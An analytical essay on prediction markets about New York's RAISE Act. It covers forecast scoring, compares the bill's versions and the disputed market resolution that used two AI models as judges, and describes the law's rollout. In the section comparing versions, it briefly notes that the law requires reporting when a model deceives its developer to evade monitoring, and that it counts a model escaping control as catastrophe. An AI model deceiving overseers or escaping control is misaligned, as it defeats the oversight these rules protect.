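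The RAISE question opened on November 28, and the 58.8 percent most likely dates from its first week, before the redline. The page has no date, but its forecast table shows only the change in the last 24 hours. On Good Judgment Open, a newly opened question about court challenges to RAISE had the same single column when its page was stored on December 26. An older question about challenges to SB 53, stored in February 2026, also had columns for the last week and the last month. The crowd had been at about 31 percent the day before the 58.8 percent reading, and no known event explains the jump, but a handful of new forecasts can swing the average that early.

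If that dating is right, the figure should be compared with the status market's 70 percent on December 6. The Good Judgment Open question was easier to satisfy. Its deadline was February 7, 2026, five weeks after that of Manifold's markets, so a signature in January would have counted. The bill only had to become law, with or without a signature, and there was no exception for a bill rewritten beyond recognition. The forecast should therefore have been at least as high as Manifold's. It was eleven points lower, which suggests that the early forecasters had not yet thought much about the question or that the two groups disagreed.

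### Scoring the forecasts

A Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. RAISE became law and both markets resolved in its favour, so a price of 80 percent scores (0.80 − 1)², or 0.04. A price of 43 percent scores 0.32, about eight times as bad, because squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight.

By this measure, the traders did worst near the end. The August and October prices scored between 0.14 and 0.17, better than a coin flip. The mid-December prices in both markets scored worse than a coin flip, although traders by then knew the deadline and the terms Hochul was proposing. A forecaster who assumed only that Hochul lets five bills in six become law would have scored 0.03, better than any known price from before she signed. Good Judgment Open's 58.8 percent scores 0.17, and the 31 percent from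 the day before scores 0.47.

Hochul's decision doesn't show whether Manifold's prices were well calibrated, because calibration means that events given a 43 percent chance happen about 43 percent of the time, and this was a single event. If the true chance on December 16 was 43 percent, the price was exactly right, even though traders scored badly when she signed. Her signature is weak evidence that the price was too low. It was 1.9 times as likely if the true chance was 80 percent as it was if the true chance was 43 percent (0.80 divided by 0.43), which would barely change a firm prior opinion. The second market adds little evidence because it covered the same decision and had some of the same traders. A proper test would need prices from dozens of bills awaiting a governor's decision, and a count of how many of those priced near 43 percent became law.

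## Whether the signed law was still the same bill

Those scores count both markets as having ended in the bill's favour. The signing market was simple to resolve. Its terms, set by the user B, required only that Hochul sign a bill called the RAISE Act, which she did on December 19. Manifold shows that the market resolved YES on January 4, 2026. Eric Neyman's status market took five days longer because he had to decide whether the promised rewrite had turned RAISE into a fundamentally different bill.

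### Four versions of the text

The table compares the bill the legislature passed in June, California's SB 53, Hochul's redline and the law she and the legislators agreed on. The June column follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and the last column follows the chapter amendment, S8828, in New York State Senate (2026). DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and an analysis by Jones Walker compare New York's law with California's. The redline column is the least certain because it rests on press reports that Hochul had copied SB 53 almost word for word.

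| | June bill | SB 53 | Redline | Agreed law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | As SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
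| Incidents to report | Critical harm, and events such as stolen model weights that show a greater risk of it | Mostly events that have already caused harm | As SB 53 | Mostly events that have already caused harm |
| Safety plans | Must describe testing "in detail" | Must cover a list of topics | As SB 53 | Must cover the topics "in detail" |
| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
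| Distilled models | Included if training cost over $5 million | No separate rule | As SB 53 | No separate rule |
| Oversight | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | California's Office of Emergency Services | No new state office reported | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The legislators won back the 72-hour deadline, but it now applies to far fewer events. Under the June bill, a company would have had to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if the theft was clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been harmed. Under the agreed law, it must report a theft of weights only if the theft results in death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The company must report that even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception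 happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Distillation means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one, which can reproduce much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The June bill counted some distilled models as frontier models in their own right. Under the agreed law, a distilled model counts only if it exceeds the general threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, which a cheaply distilled model would not do.

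The agreed law also dropped a duty to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The June bill would have let the attorney general ask a court to order a company to stop breaking the law, but the new section on violations provides only for fines. Those fines apply only to companies above the revenue threshold, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic information about their models.

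The agreed law is stricter than the June bill in some ways. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while the June bill required at least 100, and it includes harm from a model that escapes its developer's control. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also disclose their main owners and pay for the new office. The office has broad power to write further rules, which DWT notes California's law does not give its own agency.

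### How the dispute unfolded

Neyman first clarified his terms on December 6. He wrote that a substantially weakened RAISE Act would still count as "Has become law" and that only "a complete change to what the bill does" would not. An empty bill would not count, but he admitted that the exact boundary would remain ambiguous.

Five days later, after news of the redline came out, he also ruled in a comment that a near-verbatim copy of SB 53 would resolve the market NO. Manifold shows the comment alongside his sale of YES shares.

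Hochul then signed a deal that fell between the two rulings. One commenter quoted an Axios report that the sponsors had won stronger rules on reporting incidents, and concluded that this was "not a near-verbatim replacement". Neyman thought the answer was unclear because, as he understood it, the signed bill had little overlap with the original. He asked for arguments, ideally from traders without large positions. He sold his own position so that he would have no incentive to decide either way, and promised not to trade in the market again. His sale of Ṁ18,235 in NO shares made up about a quarter of all trading after December 16.

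On January 5 the market's creator proposed using two AI models, Claude Opus 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, as judges. He would give them the text of RAISE as it stood when he created the market, the final version, and the market's terms. If they disagreed, he would poll his coworkers on Slack.

The text of the deal came out that week. According to MultiState, lawmakers introduced the Assembly version, A9449, the day before the 2026 session opened. Gounardes introduced S8828 in the Senate on January 8. On January 9 Neyman reported that both models favoured "Has become law", and he resolved the market that way. His comment, in Manifold's copy of the page, does not include the models' reasons.

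### Wording and function

Very little of the June bill's wording survived. S8828 repeals the entire article that RAISE had added to state law and replaces it with a new one. Morrison Foerster found that New York and California now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, apart from a small difference in the detail New York demands. The new article keeps the RAISE name and parts of the clause on reporting incidents, including the request for a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Much of the other surviving wording is standard legal language, such as the clause that gives private citizens no right to sue. A trader who compared the texts line by line could reasonably have concluded that this was a different bill.

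But Neyman's December 6 comment was about what the bill does, and the two versions are much closer in that respect. Both require the largest AI developers to publish a safety plan, review it every year and report serious incidents within three days, and fine them if they don't comply. A lawyer named Borgia said in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that the two kinds of safety plan have "a lot of similarities" conceptually, though the newer kind emphasizes assessing and reducing risk more.

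The removal of the release ban is the best reason to think the function changed too. The ban could have kept a dangerous model off the market. Under the agreed law, the attorney general can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer decides what to promise in it. This is a severe weakening, but Neyman had said that a severely weakened bill would still count, and the June bill's other main duties have recognisable counterparts in the agreed law.

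But SB 53 would pass the same test, because it also requires safety plans and incident reports. A near-copy of it would have been a weaker RAISE Act by much the same reasoning, yet Neyman had ruled out a near-copy on December 11. The redline and the final deal should both have counted if judged by function, and neither should have if judged by wording.

Accepting the deal as the same bill, but not the redline, requires giving a lot of weight to what the legislators won in the last week. Opinions differed on how much that was. City & State described the deal as California's law with "just a handful of changes to strengthen it", while the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) called some of its provisions "a marked departure". The new office's power to write rules may turn out to matter more than anything else the legislators won, but nobody could know that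 in January.

### Which text Hochul signed

A third standard is legal continuity, meaning whether the bill with this number became law. It would be a poor standard by itself, since a bill keeps its number even if its contents are removed. But it settles the question for RAISE because Hochul signed the original text.

BillTrack50's *NY S06953* lists versions of the Senate bill from March 27, June 3 and June 10, 2025, but none from December. It records Hochul's approval on December 19, and a *2025 end of session report* lists S6953B, the June 10 version, as Chapter 699 of the laws of 2025. The strongest evidence is in S8828 itself, which repeals an article "added by a chapter of the laws of 2025" and identifies that chapter by the numbers S. 6953-B and A. 6453-B. If Hochul had signed the rewrite in December, lawmakers would have had no old article to repeal. According to an analysis in the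 National Law Review, the statute "as literally enacted" also still used the thresholds based on computing costs.

On January 1, 2026, the date in Neyman's question, the enacted law was still the June bill. It had not yet taken effect, but the winning outcome required only that the bill had become law.

Neyman seems to have missed this. Hochul signed the B version on the Senate's website, but according to Manifold's automatic summary of Neyman's December 20 comment, that version was "not the final text that was signed". The mistake is understandable, because news reports mostly described the agreed terms, and it takes some knowledge of Albany to realise that a governor can sign one text while announcing another.

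A trader could object that this strict reading makes the December 11 ruling pointless. Hochul was proposing her text as a chapter amendment, so she would have signed the original bill first even if her text had copied SB 53 exactly. The market would still have resolved to "Has become law", and anyone who had sold shares because of Neyman's ruling would have had good reason to be angry. The ruling makes more sense if he cared about the substance of the deal. But under the market's published terms, resolution depended on how far the bill had got by January 1, and lawmakers did not pass the amendment until March.

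The mistake only delayed the result. The AI models had compared the old RAISE Act with a rewrite that was still a pending bill, which was a harder case than the text Hochul had signed. If even the rewrite counted as RAISE, the signed text certainly did.

The comparison may have been even harder because it is unclear which early version of the bill Neyman gave the models. If he used the March version, published by the New York State Senate, the text still included whistleblower protections, yearly outside audits, and fines of up to 15 percent of a developer's training costs.

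### Complaints about the process

Neyman could change the value of his own shares by clarifying the terms. The December 11 ruling is the most troubling case. Manifold displays his sale of YES shares together with the comment but does not show which came first. If he sold first, the buyers paid a price that did not reflect a ruling only he knew was coming. In his defence, the ruling was bad for the shares he had been holding, and he published it where every trader could see.

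His later conduct was better. When the real dispute began, he disclosed that he had a position, sold it and stopped trading. Manifold's labels do not show which outcome he had bet against, so it is unclear which decision would have made him money. Selling removed his financial incentive before he chose how to settle the question, but he may already have gained an advantage from knowing his own views.

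Manifold's AI-written summary of the December 11 ruling changed "NO", which was not one of the market's three outcomes, to "Not approved by the legislature". Neyman had earlier used "YES" to mean "Has become law", so by "NO" he probably meant only that "Has become law" would lose. If Hochul's redline had gone through unchanged, holders of each of the other two outcomes could have claimed to have won. The summary was still on the page after the market closed.

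Neyman chose the AI models that would act as judges and what to show them. Two models trained on much of the same material may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts. But he announced the method in advance, including what he would do if the models disagreed, and invited objections. The models also held no shares, unlike the traders who would otherwise have argued over the resolution. He never needed his fallback, which was weaker because colleagues might have known what he hoped for.

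The main flaw was Neyman's question, which a better judge would not have fixed. He planned to ask whether two texts overlapped enough, but he first needed to find out which text had become law.

### The law in 2026

The Senate passed S8828 on January 28 and the Assembly on March 11. Hochul signed it on March 27 as Chapter 96 of the Laws of 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The bill moved the RAISE Act's effective date to January 1, 2027.

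The original act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was March 19, and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives that as the date it entered into force. The June version, including its release ban, therefore seems to have been formally in force for eight days before the amendment. However, Digital Policy Alert describes a grace period and lists the duties from the amendment, which Hochul had not signed by that date.

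The new oversight office is called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. On September 21, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, previously head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened its registration portal on November 10. Large frontier developers have until January 1 to register, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The law names no companies, but Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among those that must register.

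On November 17 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). She can sue companies that break it. The public may learn little from the incident reports, because the amendment exempts them from the state's public records law. From 2028 the office will send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymised totals.

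The law could still end up in court. Skadden warned in January 2026, in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, that the Justice Department might challenge it, and in April DWT suggested that the New York and California laws could be "prime targets". Spangler's September article describes the federal task force set up to bring such cases and quotes a White House official criticising "a patchwork of conflicting state laws", but it mentions no suit against New York.
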